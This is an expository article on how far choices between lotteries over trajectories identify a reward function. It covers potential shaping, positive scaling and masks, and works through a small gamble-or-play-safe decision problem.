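# Recovering a Reward Function from Preferences over Lotteries of Trajectories

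## Rewards, lotteries and what it means to recover a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to maximize a numerical score, the reward. Someone has to supply the rule that assigns this score, called the reward function. That is easy in a board game, where a win can score 1 and a loss 0, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for most of what people want done, such as driving considerately or writing a useful summary. Reward learning instead starts from evidence about what a person wants, such as her behaviour or her choices between options, and looks for a reward function that would account for it.

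Many reward functions account for the same evidence equally well, and some still do however much evidence is collected. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out, for several kinds of evidence, which reward functions cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. One kind is choices between lotteries whose prizes are trajectories, or whole courses of behaviour. Since the 1940s, decision theory has had an exact account of what choices between lotteries imply about the value of the prizes. The remaining step is to recover the rewards along a trajectory from the value of the whole trajectory.

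### A small decision problem

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the version Skalse and colleagues use, the reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

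A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state onward: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Its return G is the sum of the rewards along it, each discounted by how late it comes:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Trajectories are formally infinite, so a task that ends includes a terminal state that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward.

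Now take γ = 0.9 and a single starting state with two actions, "safe" and "gamble". "Safe" leads to state m, and "gamble" leads to state w or state l, each with probability 0.5. The first step gives a reward of 0. Any action then ends the trajectory, with a reward of 4 from m, 10 from w and 0 from l. This final reward comes one step later, so it is multiplied by 0.9, which gives a return of 3.6 for the safe trajectory, 9 for a win and 0 for a loss. The gamble's expected return is 4.5, which is more than 3.6, so someone with this reward function gambles.

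A reward function for this small problem is a list of 50 numbers, one for each combination of five states, two actions and five next states. Only 11 of these transitions can happen. No choice made in this problem gives any information about the rewards of the other 39, such as the reward for choosing "safe" at the start and landing in w. An arbitrary change to the rewards of a given set of transitions is called a mask. A mask of the impossible transitions leaves this kind of data unchanged, which is the most trivial reason why a reward function can never be fully recovered from it.

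### Preferences over lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. The gamble is a lottery with half the probability on the winning trajectory and half on the losing one. The safe action is a degenerate lottery, with all the probability on a single trajectory. An experimenter can also offer lotteries that no policy in the problem can produce, such as a 40% chance of the winning trajectory and a 60% chance of the losing one.

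John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem about such choices. It rests on four axioms, which *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies to lotteries over trajectories. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds M at least as good as N, and N at least as good as K, then she finds M at least as good as K. Continuity means that if she ranks N between M and K, then some mixture of M and K is as good to her as N. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between them. For example, if she prefers the gamble to the safe option, she still prefers it when a coin toss first decides whether she gets her choice or the losing trajectory.

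A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each trajectory, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For recovering rewards, the theorem's uniqueness clause matters most. Two utility functions u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v = a·u + b for some positive number a and some constant b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the standard term for this, "unique up to positive affine transformation".

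In the example, losing, playing safe and winning have utilities of 0, 3.6 and 9. The lottery that continuity guarantees is as good as playing safe therefore has a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, since 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Doubling the utilities and adding 7 gives 7, 14.2 and 25, which leaves the safe trajectory 40% of the way up from the worst to the best. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 12.96 and 81, which keeps the order but puts the safe trajectory only 16% of the way up. A person with those utilities would give up the safe trajectory for any chance of winning above 16%. Choices between lotteries reveal both the order of the options, which is ordinal information, and the ratios of the differences between their utilities, which are cardinal information.

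Two things the theorem leaves open are worth having in view. The probabilities in it are given: von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and not as the chooser's private degrees of belief. And utility need not be money. Suppose the three final prizes were 4, 10 and 0 thousand dollars, and the person took the safe one. She has not broken any axiom. Put the final rewards for playing safe and losing at 4 and 0, and her choice just means that the reward for winning is below 8, whatever the sum on the cheque. Her dislike of risk goes into the reward function. (Whether real people obey the axioms is an empirical question, and the experimental record is not flattering.)

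A utility for each trajectory does not by itself give a reward for each transition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the four axioms do not use the fact that a trajectory consists of steps, so further assumptions are needed. Their axiom of memorylessness is that a person's preference between two continuations does not depend on what has already happened. The utility of a trajectory then equals the reward of its first transition plus some multiple of the utility of the rest. The multiple may vary with the transition, and the discounted return is the special case in which it is always γ. Under a further axiom, additivity, the utility is an undiscounted sum of rewards.

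These restrictions rule out some plausible preferences. A tourist who would enjoy either of two museums, but not the same one twice, violates memorylessness unless the state records where she has been. In the running example, the restriction doesn't rule out any utilities, because each of the three trajectories has its own final step, and the rewards for those steps can be set to match any three utilities. In larger problems, where trajectories share transitions, it does rule some out. The identification results of Skalse and colleagues assume that the restriction holds. They take the person's utility for a trajectory to be the return G, and treat only the underlying reward function as unknown.

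### What unlimited data can fix

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f of the reward, where f(R) is everything one would ever observe from that source if R were the true reward function. For lotteries, f(R) records which lottery the person prefers in every possible pair. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. So f sorts all reward functions into groups that share the same output, and the most one can ask of a learning method is that it finds a member of the group containing the true reward.

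The groups are usually infinite, so we describe them by the changes that turn one member into another instead of listing their members. A source identifies the reward up to a certain set of changes when two reward functions give the same data if and only if some change in the set turns one into the other. The "only if" makes this a strong claim, because it requires every change outside the set to make a difference somewhere in the data. The uniqueness clause of the last section is a statement of this form about utilities: preferences over lotteries identify the utility of trajectories up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

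Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Let g(R) be what we want to obtain from a reward function R, such as the best policy under R. The ambiguity is harmless for that use when all reward functions in the same group give the same value of g.

Suppose we know only that the person gambled the one time she faced the example, and that she always takes the option she values more. A reward function that assigns 10 to winning fits these data, and so does one that assigns 100. The ambiguity is harmless if we want to choose for her in the same problem, because the gamble is better under both. It matters if we want to choose for her when the chance of winning has dropped to 30%. Under the first reward function, the gamble is now worth 2.7 and playing safe is worth 3.6, so she should decline. Under the second, the gamble is worth 27, so she should take it.

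Asking her about more lotteries would have separated the two. Her single choice is one entry in the complete list of her lottery preferences, so any two reward functions that agree on the whole list also agree on that choice. In general, anything computed from data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so if a source is too ambiguous for some purpose, processing its output will not help, and a different or additional source is needed.

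All this concerns an ideal limit, as Skalse and colleagues stress. A finite data set leaves more possibilities open than an infinite one, and if the person does not choose in the way the method assumes, the method may converge on a reward outside the right group. An identification result is therefore an upper bound on what we can learn from a data source, and it is useful because we can establish it before choosing an algorithm.

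The oldest kind of data for recovering a reward is the behaviour of an expert. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats an expert who picks better actions more often, but not always. Given the transition probabilities and the discount, her behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state, a result the note traces to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Narrowing the reward further requires restricting its form or fixing the potential by convention. Potentials also arise when the data are preferences over lotteries.

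### Potential shaping

A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, with zero for terminal states. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s′. The idea comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). When the real reward comes late and rarely, bonuses for progress help a program learn. But if the program earns a bonus for approaching the goal and gets no penalty for retreating, it can go in circles and collect bonuses forever. When the bonuses are differences of a potential, the program loses what it gained by approaching the goal when it retreats.

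The algebra is short. Over the first two steps of a trajectory, with the second step discounted by γ, shaping adds

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The next step cancels the term in Φ(s₂) in the same way, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the trajectory has reached a terminal state by then, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If it never reaches one, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero as n grows, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero and Φ is bounded. Either way, shaping changes the return of a complete trajectory by −Φ(s₀), the negative of the potential at its start. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to travel between two points depends only on the endpoints.

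Here is the example again, with potentials of 2 at the start, 10 at m, 0 at w and −10 at l.

| Trajectory | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, then 4 | 3.6 | 7, then −6 | 1.6 |
| Gamble and win | 0, then 10 | 9 | −2, then 10 | 7 |
| Gamble and lose | 0, then 0 | 0 | −11, then 10 | −2 |

Shaping lowers every return by exactly 2, so the gamble is now worth 2.5 and playing safe 1.6, which leaves the gamble ahead by 0.9, as before. The individual rewards, though, look like a different person's goals, because the safe route ends in a penalty of 6 and the last step after losing gives the same reward as the last step after winning.

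The policy does not control where a trajectory starts, so shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse: without more knowledge of the decision process, any change other than shaping and positive scaling (multiplying every reward by the same positive number) can lead to suboptimal policies. The guarantee assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that revise the bonuses during training, for which the 1999 argument is not sufficient by itself.

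Cutting a trajectory short brings back the end term. For a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds this term by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential. With the discount of 0.99 used there, the bound is about 4% of the largest potential, which is small enough to ignore for many purposes, but it would not be small for a piece of two or three steps.

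If there are several starting states and Φ differs between them, shaping lowers some returns by more than others. For example, a trajectory with a return of 5 from one start and a trajectory with a return of 4 from another swap order if Φ is 3 at the first start and 0 at the second. A preference between those two trajectories would reveal the change. Shaping shifts all returns by the same amount only if the potential has the same value k at every starting state. Skalse and colleagues call such a potential "k-initial", and a plainer name for adding one is equal-start shaping. The running example has only one starting state, so all potential shaping in it is equal-start shaping.

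## Choosing between lotteries over whole trajectories

Equal-start shaping lowers every return by the same amount, positive scaling multiplies every return by the same number, and a mask of unreachable transitions leaves every return unchanged. None of these changes can alter a person's choices between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.12 that only these three changes and their combinations have this property, so preferences over all lotteries of possible trajectories from starting states identify the reward function up to those changes.

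A transition is reachable if some possible trajectory from a starting state contains it. Impossible transitions are therefore unreachable, but some possible ones can be too. Suppose the running example also had a cellar, a state with a way out but no way in. Leaving the cellar would be possible, but no trajectory from a starting state would include it, so preferences over lotteries would give no information about the reward for leaving. The example has no such state, and its only unreachable transitions are the 39 impossible ones.

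We have already proved one half of the theorem, since all three changes leave the choices as they were. For the other half, we take two arbitrary reward functions that lead to the same choices and find a potential and a scale that turn one into the other. We first use the choices to relate their returns, then use the returns to relate their rewards.

### From choices to returns

In the example, playing safe has a return of 3.6, winning 9 and losing 0. Suppose an experimenter knows only that the person likes winning best and losing least. He asks her to choose between the safe trajectory and a lottery that gives her the winning trajectory with probability p and the losing one otherwise. She accepts the lottery at p = 0.5, where it is worth 4.5 to her, refuses it at 0.25 (worth 2.25) and 0.375 (about 3.4), and accepts it at 0.4375 (about 3.9). Each answer halves the interval containing the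 probability at which she is indifferent, which is 0.4, so ten questions locate it to within a thousandth.

She only picks one option or the other, and the number comes from the probabilities in the questions. If the experimenter had asked her only about sure trajectories, he could have learned only that she ranks these three with winning first, playing safe second and losing last. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also ties the construction of a cardinal utility to preferences over lotteries, but adds that when answers are noisy, how often the person prefers each option in ordinary comparisons can also carry information about the proportions between rewards.

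The safe trajectory must therefore be 40% of the way from losing to winning under every reward function that fits her choices. The experimenter can use the same question to place any other trajectory between these two. For a trajectory she likes better than winning, such as a jackpot, the experimenter looks for the probability q at which she finds "jackpot with probability q, otherwise lose" as good as winning. If q is 0.5, the jackpot is twice as far from losing as winning is.

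In this way her choices place every trajectory on a scale with losing at 0 and winning at 1. The only freedom left is which returns to assign to those two reference points. So if G and G′ are the returns under two reward functions that fit the same choices, then

G′ = cG − k

for some positive number c and some constant k. This is the uniqueness clause of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with the constant written as −k because it will turn out to be a potential. Their own proof covers finitely many outcomes, and a problem with loops has infinitely many trajectories. Skalse and colleagues rely on a later extension by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn for that case, although the argument with two reference points already handles the trajectories one at a time.

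### From returns to rewards

Let R and R′ be the two reward functions. Multiplying R by c multiplies its returns by c, so the return under cR exceeds the return under R′ by k on every possible trajectory from a starting state.

The person never chooses between trajectories that begin in the middle of the problem, so what can we know about the gap there? Take a reachable state s and any possible trajectory ξ from s onward. Because s is reachable, some path ζ of n steps leads to it from a starting state. The return of the path followed by the trajectory is G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ). Using this for both reward functions and subtracting gives

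k = [cG(ζ) − G′(ζ)] + γⁿ[cG(ξ) − G′(ξ)],

and therefore

cG(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − cG(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain ξ, so the gap doesn't depend on what happens after s. The left-hand side does not contain ζ, so the gap doesn't depend on how the trajectory got to s either. It therefore depends only on s, and we can call it Φ(s).

This Φ meets the conditions for equal-start shaping. At a starting state, the path ζ can be empty, so n is 0 and the formula gives Φ(s) = k. At a terminal state both returns are 0, and so is the gap. For a transition from s to s′ followed by a trajectory ξ′, the return is the reward of the transition plus γ times the return of ξ′. The gap at s is then

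Φ(s) = cR(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′),

which rearranges to

R′(s, a, s′) = cR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

So R′ is R scaled by c and shaped with Φ on every reachable transition. The mask covers the unreachable transitions, where R′ can take any value. This completes the proof.

Skalse and colleagues split this argument into two lemmas. By Lemma B.3, two return functions differ by a constant k exactly when equal-start shaping with that k, plus a mask, turns one reward function into the other. By Lemma B.4, one return function is c times the other exactly when the reward functions are related through scaling by c, a mask, and shaping whose potential is zero at every starting state. Skalse and Abate (2024) also prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the order of the steps makes no difference. For example, shaping with a potential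 of 2 at m and then doubling all rewards gives the same result as doubling first and then shaping with a potential of 4.

Jenner and colleagues give a version of the central step in terms of their conservative force fields. They show that if the return of a reward function depends only on where the trajectory begins, then the reward function consists only of potential shaping. Here, we apply this to the difference between R′ and cR. Their condition concerns trajectories from every state, and the path ζ lets us derive it from choices that concern only starting states.

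To apply the proof to the example, let Φ be 2 at m and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at m now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and leaving it gives 4 − 2 = 2. The return of the safe trajectory is still 1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6. Someone who had only the two reward functions could recover Φ(m) by subtracting the new return from m onward from the original one, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. A person with the new reward function seems to care about reaching safety as well as about the prize, but her preferences over lotteries of whole trajectories are the same as those of someone who cares only about the prize.

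An experimenter could also ask about trajectories that the environment doesn't allow, such as one in which the safe action leads to a win. Skalse and Abate prove the step from returns to rewards for all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones. In that version the mask disappears, so the rewards of the 39 impossible transitions would also be fixed, up to the same shaping and scaling. It is unclear whether a real person's answers about impossible events would mean anything.

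### Choosing where to start

The proof used a single constant k for all trajectories, which is valid because a lottery may mix trajectories from different starting states. Suppose the example had a second starting state with two routes, worth 6 and 2. The experimenter can ask the person how likely a win from the first start must be, with a loss from the first start otherwise, before she would accept that lottery in place of the better route from the second start. Her answer is two thirds, because the route is worth 6, a win 9 and a loss 0. A potential of 3 at the second start and 0 at the first would lower the better route's return to 3 and her answer to one third, so her actual answer rules this potential out.

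A question of this kind lets her choose where to start, and in many problems that choice isn't hers. Suppose a fair coin settles the starting state, and every lottery on offer respects the coin, with half its probability on trajectories from each start. The same potential now lowers the expected return of every lottery by 1.5, and no choice changes. The equal-start condition is gone, and all potential shaping becomes undetectable. (Lotteries that come from running a policy are always of this restricted kind.)

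The experimenter loses any information about whether she would rather be at one start or the other, but he keeps the common scale. If he offers her one lottery that combines winning from the first start with the worse route from the second, and another that combines playing safe from the first with the better route from the second, she takes the lottery with the win, because its expected return is 5.5 and the other's is 4.8. Her choice shows that the gain of 5.4 from winning at the first start outweighs the loss of 4 from taking the worse route at the second. If we doubled only the returns of the two routes from the second start, the loss would grow to 8 and her choice would reverse. Each starting state can therefore have its own zero point, but all of them must use the same unit.

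### Counting what remains open

Apart from the masked transitions, six rewards matter in the example: three for arriving at m, w and l, and three for leaving them. The two actions that end the trajectory earn the same reward, so they are counted as one. The table lists six changes to the reward and, for each, the probability of winning at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and playing safe.

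| Change | Rewards for arriving at m, w, l | Rewards for leaving m, w, l | Returns of safe, win, lose | Indifference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 10, 0 | 3.6, 9, 0 | 0.4 |
| Φ(m) = 2 | 1.8, 0, 0 | 2, 10, 0 | 3.6, 9, 0 | 0.4 |
| Φ(w) = 2 | 0, 1.8, 0 | 4, 8, 0 | 3.6, 9, 0 | 0.4 |
| Φ(l) = 2 | 0, 0, 1.8 | 4, 10, −2 | 3.6, 9, 0 | 0.4 |
| Φ(start) = k = 2 | −2, −2, −2 | 4, 10, 0 | 1.6, 7, −2 | 0.4 |
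| All rewards doubled | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 0 | 7.2, 18, 0 | 0.4 |
| Reward for leaving m raised to 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 4.5, 9, 0 | 0.5 |

We can change five things about the reward function independently without affecting her choices: the potentials at m, w and l, the shift k, and the scale. Starting from six numbers, that leaves one identified number, the 0.4. We also need to know which trajectory she likes best, because reversing the sign of every reward makes losing the best outcome but keeps the safe trajectory 40% of the way from losing to winning. If we count the two final actions separately, nine rewards matter and lotteries identify four numbers. The three additional numbers show that, in each of the three states, she doesn't care which action ends the trajectory.

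Even unlimited data leaves five of the example's six directions undetectable, but the example exaggerates the problem because no two of its trajectories share a transition. In general, the potential has one free value for each state that is neither a starting state nor a terminal one, and the shift and the scale add two more undetectable directions. The number of rewards grows with the number of transitions, which is usually much larger than the number of states. If a problem has 100 states, including one starting state and one terminal state, and each of four actions has two possible outcomes, then 792 rewards matter when everything is reachable. Of the 792 directions, 100 are undetectable, and choices between lotteries identify the remaining 692 numbers.

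Reporting the return of each trajectory as a number would demand more of the person than choosing between lotteries, and the only additional information it would provide is the shift and the scale. Skalse and colleagues show that such reports would identify the reward function up to a mask and shaping whose potential is zero at every starting state. In the example, the potentials at m, w and l would still be undetermined.

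The list omits adding a constant to the reward of every step before the end, because this can change her choices. In the example, adding 1 to each of these rewards raises all three returns by 1.9 and leaves her choices the same, but only because all three trajectories take two steps. If the safe route took three, its return would rise by 2.71, making it more attractive relative to the others. A bonus for every step is undetectable when all trajectories have the same length, or when none of them ever ends, as in problems without terminal states. Otherwise, the bonus favors longer trajectories, and its effect shows up in her choices between lotteries.

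None of the five directions matters when we choose on the person's behalf in the same problem, because every reward function in the group ranks all lotteries the same way. The scale matters when we combine her reward with something else. Suppose we add up the returns of two people, and the second values the safe trajectory at 5 and the other two at 0. Playing safe totals 8.6 and the gamble 4.5, so we play safe. If the second person valued the safe trajectory at 0.5 instead, she would make the same choices between lotteries, but playing safe would total 4.1 and we would gamble. We can't tell which total is right from either person's choices between lotteries over these trajectories.

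### Rewards that depend on less

Many methods assume that the reward depends only on the state, or only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues point out that this assumption can only reduce the ambiguity, because it excludes any transformed reward without this form. It restricts shaping because the term that shaping adds, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), normally depends on the next state.

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, gambling must earn the same immediate reward whether it leads to w or to l, so shaping is allowed only if Φ(w) = Φ(l). This reduces the number of rewards that matter from six to five, and the number of undetectable directions from five to four. If the reward depends only on the state, playing safe and gambling must also earn the same reward at the first step, which requires the same potential at m, w and l. That leaves four rewards and three undetectable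 directions. In each case there is one more reward than there are undetectable directions, so her choices determine a single number, the same 0.4 as before. The simpler forms make the answer look more definite because they exclude alternatives in advance, but we learn nothing more about her from her choices.

We can drop the mask from the example in the same way. With five states and two actions, a reward that depends on state and action is a list of ten numbers. The two for the terminal state are zero, and trajectories from the start can reach the state-action pairs for the other eight. The reward for playing safe and somehow landing in w now has a value, because we assumed it equals the reward for playing safe and landing in m.

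How much shaping remains possible depends on the structure of the problem. If the state and action determine the next state, a reward that depends on state and action allows every potential. For rewards that depend only on the state, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives an exact condition for expert behaviour to identify the reward up to an added constant: Φ(s) minus the discounted average of Φ at the next state must be independent of the action only when Φ is constant. The running example fails this condition. If Φ is 0 at the start and at m, 1 at w and −1 at l, its average after gambling is 0, the same as after playing safe. The corresponding change lowers the reward for leaving w from 10 to 9 and raises the reward for leaving l from 0 to 1.

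Under the changed rewards, the gamble is still worth 4.5 and playing safe is still worth 3.6, so an expert who can only choose between them behaves exactly as before. Lotteries reveal the change because the experimenter can vary the odds, which are fixed for the expert. Winning is now worth 8.1 and losing 0.9, so the person is indifferent between playing safe and the lottery when the probability of winning is 0.375, instead of 0.4.

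When an engineer designs a task, restricting the reward to depend only on state and action usually doesn't matter, because extra states can carry whatever information the reward needs. When the task is to learn what a person wants, we may have no data about those extra states, and the restriction becomes a claim about the person's preferences. Suppose two games of chance both lead to w (a win) or l (a loss), and a person enjoys the moment of winning in one game but not in the other. No reward that depends only on state and action fits her preferences, since it would have to assign the same value to the difference between winning and losing in both games. Skalse and Abate add that a restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it and the learning algorithm always returns a reward function that does.

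### When all trajectories are equally good

The method of finding indifference probabilities needs two trajectories that the person ranks differently. If all returns are equal, no such pair exists, and she is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem still holds, but scaling adds no further reward functions. Every reward function that fits her choices can be obtained from the zero reward by equal-start shaping and a mask, so the example has four undetectable directions instead of five. The scale c has to be positive because a scale of 0 would make all returns equal for any person.

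The rewards can differ between transitions even when she is indifferent between all trajectories. For example, shaping the zero reward with potentials of 2 at the start, 10 at m, 0 at w and −10 at l gives rewards of 7, −2 and −11 for arriving at m, w and l, and rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for leaving them. She is still indifferent because every trajectory has a return of −2.

Near this case, small differences in reward can reverse her preferences. If we add 0.04 to the reward for leaving m and 0.1 to the reward for leaving w, she prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. If we subtract the same amounts instead, she has the opposite preferences. The two lists of rewards differ by at most 0.2 in any entry, while the entries range from −11 to 10. Skalse and Abate use a pair of this kind in proving that requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't remove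 the problem, since shaping can supply whatever size is missing. The distance between two lists of rewards is therefore a poor measure of how well a learned reward function captures someone's preferences. It is better to compare the preferences over lotteries that the two reward functions imply.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem concerns a person who ranks lotteries by expected return. If she treats probabilities in some other way, the calculation still produces a number, but that number combines her reward with her attitude to uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) argues that reward learning in general can confuse what people value with how they weigh uncertainty when it assumes expected utility. An indifference probability of 0.5 might mean that the reward for leaving m is 5, or that it is 4 and the person distrusts gambles.

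It also assumes that her utility for a trajectory is a discounted sum of rewards for single transitions. If it isn't, her choices in a larger problem might fit no reward function at all, which would at least show that something is wrong. Random rewards, which can differ each time the same transition occurs, are a milder complication. Skalse and colleagues note that ranking by expected return then depends only on the average reward of each transition, so the data also don't determine the spread around that average.

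The discount also has to be known, and a small error in it can change which trajectory looks better. Suppose a learning algorithm chooses the reward function with a potential of 1,000 at m and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at m gives 900 and leaving it gives −996, so with a discount of 0.9 the safe trajectory still has a return of 3.6. With a discount of 0.89, the same reward function gives it a return of 13.56, while winning is worth 8.9, so playing safe looks better than a certain win. The error in the return equals the error in the discount times the potential, and the lottery data don't limit the size of the potential. Few algorithms would choose such a contorted reward function if a simpler one fitted equally well, but her choices don't rule it out. For data sources that leave potential shaping entirely undetermined, Skalse and Abate prove that no difference in the discount is small enough to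 be safe, except in trivial environments.

Lotteries can sometimes reveal the discount too. If the person could wait one step before choosing, the difference in value between winning and losing after the wait would be 0.9 times the difference without it, and choices between lotteries determine such ratios. In the current example, every prize arrives at the same time, so her choices don't reveal the discount.

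The last assumption is that she can answer unlimited questions without error. The unlimited number of questions is the easier part to relax. After the four questions above, the experimenter knows that her indifference probability lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. If the reward is 10 for winning, 0 for losing and 0 for arriving anywhere, the reward for leaving m lies between 3.75 and 4.375. This is enough to choose for her between playing safe and gambling on a win, unless the chance of winning is between 0.375 and 0.4375.

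Errors are worse. Suppose she misreads the first question and refuses the lottery at p = 0.5, although she prefers it. The experimenter concludes that her indifference probability is above 0.5 and never asks about lower probabilities. She answers every later question correctly, accepting the lottery at 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. His estimate converges on 0.5, which puts the reward for leaving m at 5 instead of 4, and more questions of the same kind only make him more confident in this wrong value.

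## Comparing single trajectories, with and without noise

Researchers in reward learning seldom ask people to compare lotteries. They usually show someone two examples of behaviour and ask which is better. A single trajectory is a degenerate lottery, one whose outcome is certain, so a person's ranking of trajectories contains at most as much information as her choices between lotteries. The difference in information depends on whether rewards arrive at different times and on what kind of mistakes she makes.

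### Rankings without errors

In the running example, error-free comparisons of sure trajectories show only that winning ranks first, playing safe second and losing last. If the reward for leaving m rises from 4 to 6, the return of the safe trajectory rises from 3.6 to 5.4, which is still between 0 and 9, so the ranking stays the same. The gamble is still worth 4.5, so she should gamble when the reward is 4 and play safe when it is 6, but her answers are the same in both cases.

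Any reward between 0 and 10 for leaving m fits the ranking, and the best action changes when that reward crosses 5. In the example, choices between lotteries fixed only one number, the indifference probability of 0.4. With only the ranking, that probability could be anything between 0 and 1.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses nearly the same problem to prove that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy. Playing safe gives a reward of 0, while gambling gives an even chance of losing, for −10, or winning, for some reward r. Every positive r ranks these three outcomes the same way, but gambling is the better choice only if r is above 10. The proof assumes that people compare trajectories by the rewards in them. If they instead compared them by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a trajectory fell short of the best available ones, they would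 prefer the safe trajectory even to a lucky win whenever gambling was a mistake. Their answers would then show whether r is above or below 10.

When outcomes are random, knowing only the order of trajectories is not enough to find an optimal policy. If every action had one certain result, each deterministic policy would produce one trajectory from each starting state, and it would be enough to know which of these is best. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources leave only ambiguity that does not prevent computing an optimal policy in the same problem. Error-free comparisons are a notable exception because they reveal only the order.

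Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.11 that the three changes that preserve preferences over lotteries (equal-start shaping, positive scaling and a mask of the unreachable transitions) also preserve the ranking of single trajectories. No other changes preserve preferences over lotteries, but others can preserve the ranking, such as raising the reward for leaving m from 4 to 6. In a remark after the proof, they note that some problems allow such further changes and that describing all of them may require new classes of transformation. They leave the exact ambiguity as an open problem.

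### Time as a measuring rod

The running example is the worst case for rankings, because each trajectory contains a single prize and all the prizes come at the same time. Suppose the problem starts over after each prize, so a trajectory is an endless series of rounds. A round takes two steps, so each round counts 0.81 times as much as the previous one. Within a round, playing safe is still worth 3.6, winning 9 and losing 0.

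The person next compares playing safe in every round with winning the first three rounds and losing all the others. The first round carries 19% of the total weight of all rounds, the first two 34.4%, and the first three 46.9%, so the three wins are worth 46.9% as much as winning forever. Playing safe forever is worth 40% as much if the reward for leaving m is 4, and 60% if it is 6. She therefore prefers the three wins if the reward is 4 and playing safe if it is 6, so a single comparison of sure trajectories distinguishes the two reward functions.

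The experimenter can continue as he did with lotteries. She prefers playing safe forever to two wins followed by losses, so he adds a win in a later round. Wins in rounds 1, 2 and 7 are worth 39.8% as much as winning forever, and another win in round 22 brings this to 39.98%. He can get as close to 40% as he likes by choosing which rounds are wins. The share of the total weight that falls on winning rounds replaces the probability of winning used in a lottery.

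Measurement theorists call this principle additive conjoint measurement. When the value of a whole is the sum of the contributions of its parts, a change in one part can serve as a unit for measuring differences in another, and the order of the wholes can fix the ratios between those differences. Economists have long applied this to time. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) sorts the axiom systems for discounted utility into two groups. One starts from preferences over consumption streams known with certainty, as the economist Tjalling Koopmans did in the 1960s, and the other starts from uncertain streams and uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Without lotteries, the additive form has to come from assumptions about time. One such assumption in *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) is time separability, which means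 that a preference concerning today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what one consumes from the third period onward.

### A theorem about all conceivable trajectories

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rewards that depend on the state and the action, with a discount of at least 0.5. They prove that if two such reward functions lead to the same ranking of all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including ones that the environment can't produce, then their returns G and G′ satisfy G′ = cG − k for some positive c and some constant k, just as with lotteries.

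For each state-action pair, the proof adds up the discounted weight of the steps at which the pair occurs. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), and the return is the sum of each pair's weight times its reward. With three pairs, we can draw every trajectory as a point in a triangle whose corners are the trajectories that repeat a single pair forever. If γ is at least 0.5, every point on every edge corresponds to a trajectory, because a suitable choice of steps can give either of the edge's two pairs any share of the weight.

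The first reward function gives the same return everywhere along one line through the centre of the triangle. This line meets the boundary at two points, with a trajectory at each. The person is indifferent between these two trajectories, so the second reward function must also give them equal returns, and its lines of equal return run in the same direction. The two returns can then differ only by a scale and a constant, and the scale is positive because both rank the trajectories in the same order. With more than three pairs, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex and the line becomes a plane, but the argument is the same.

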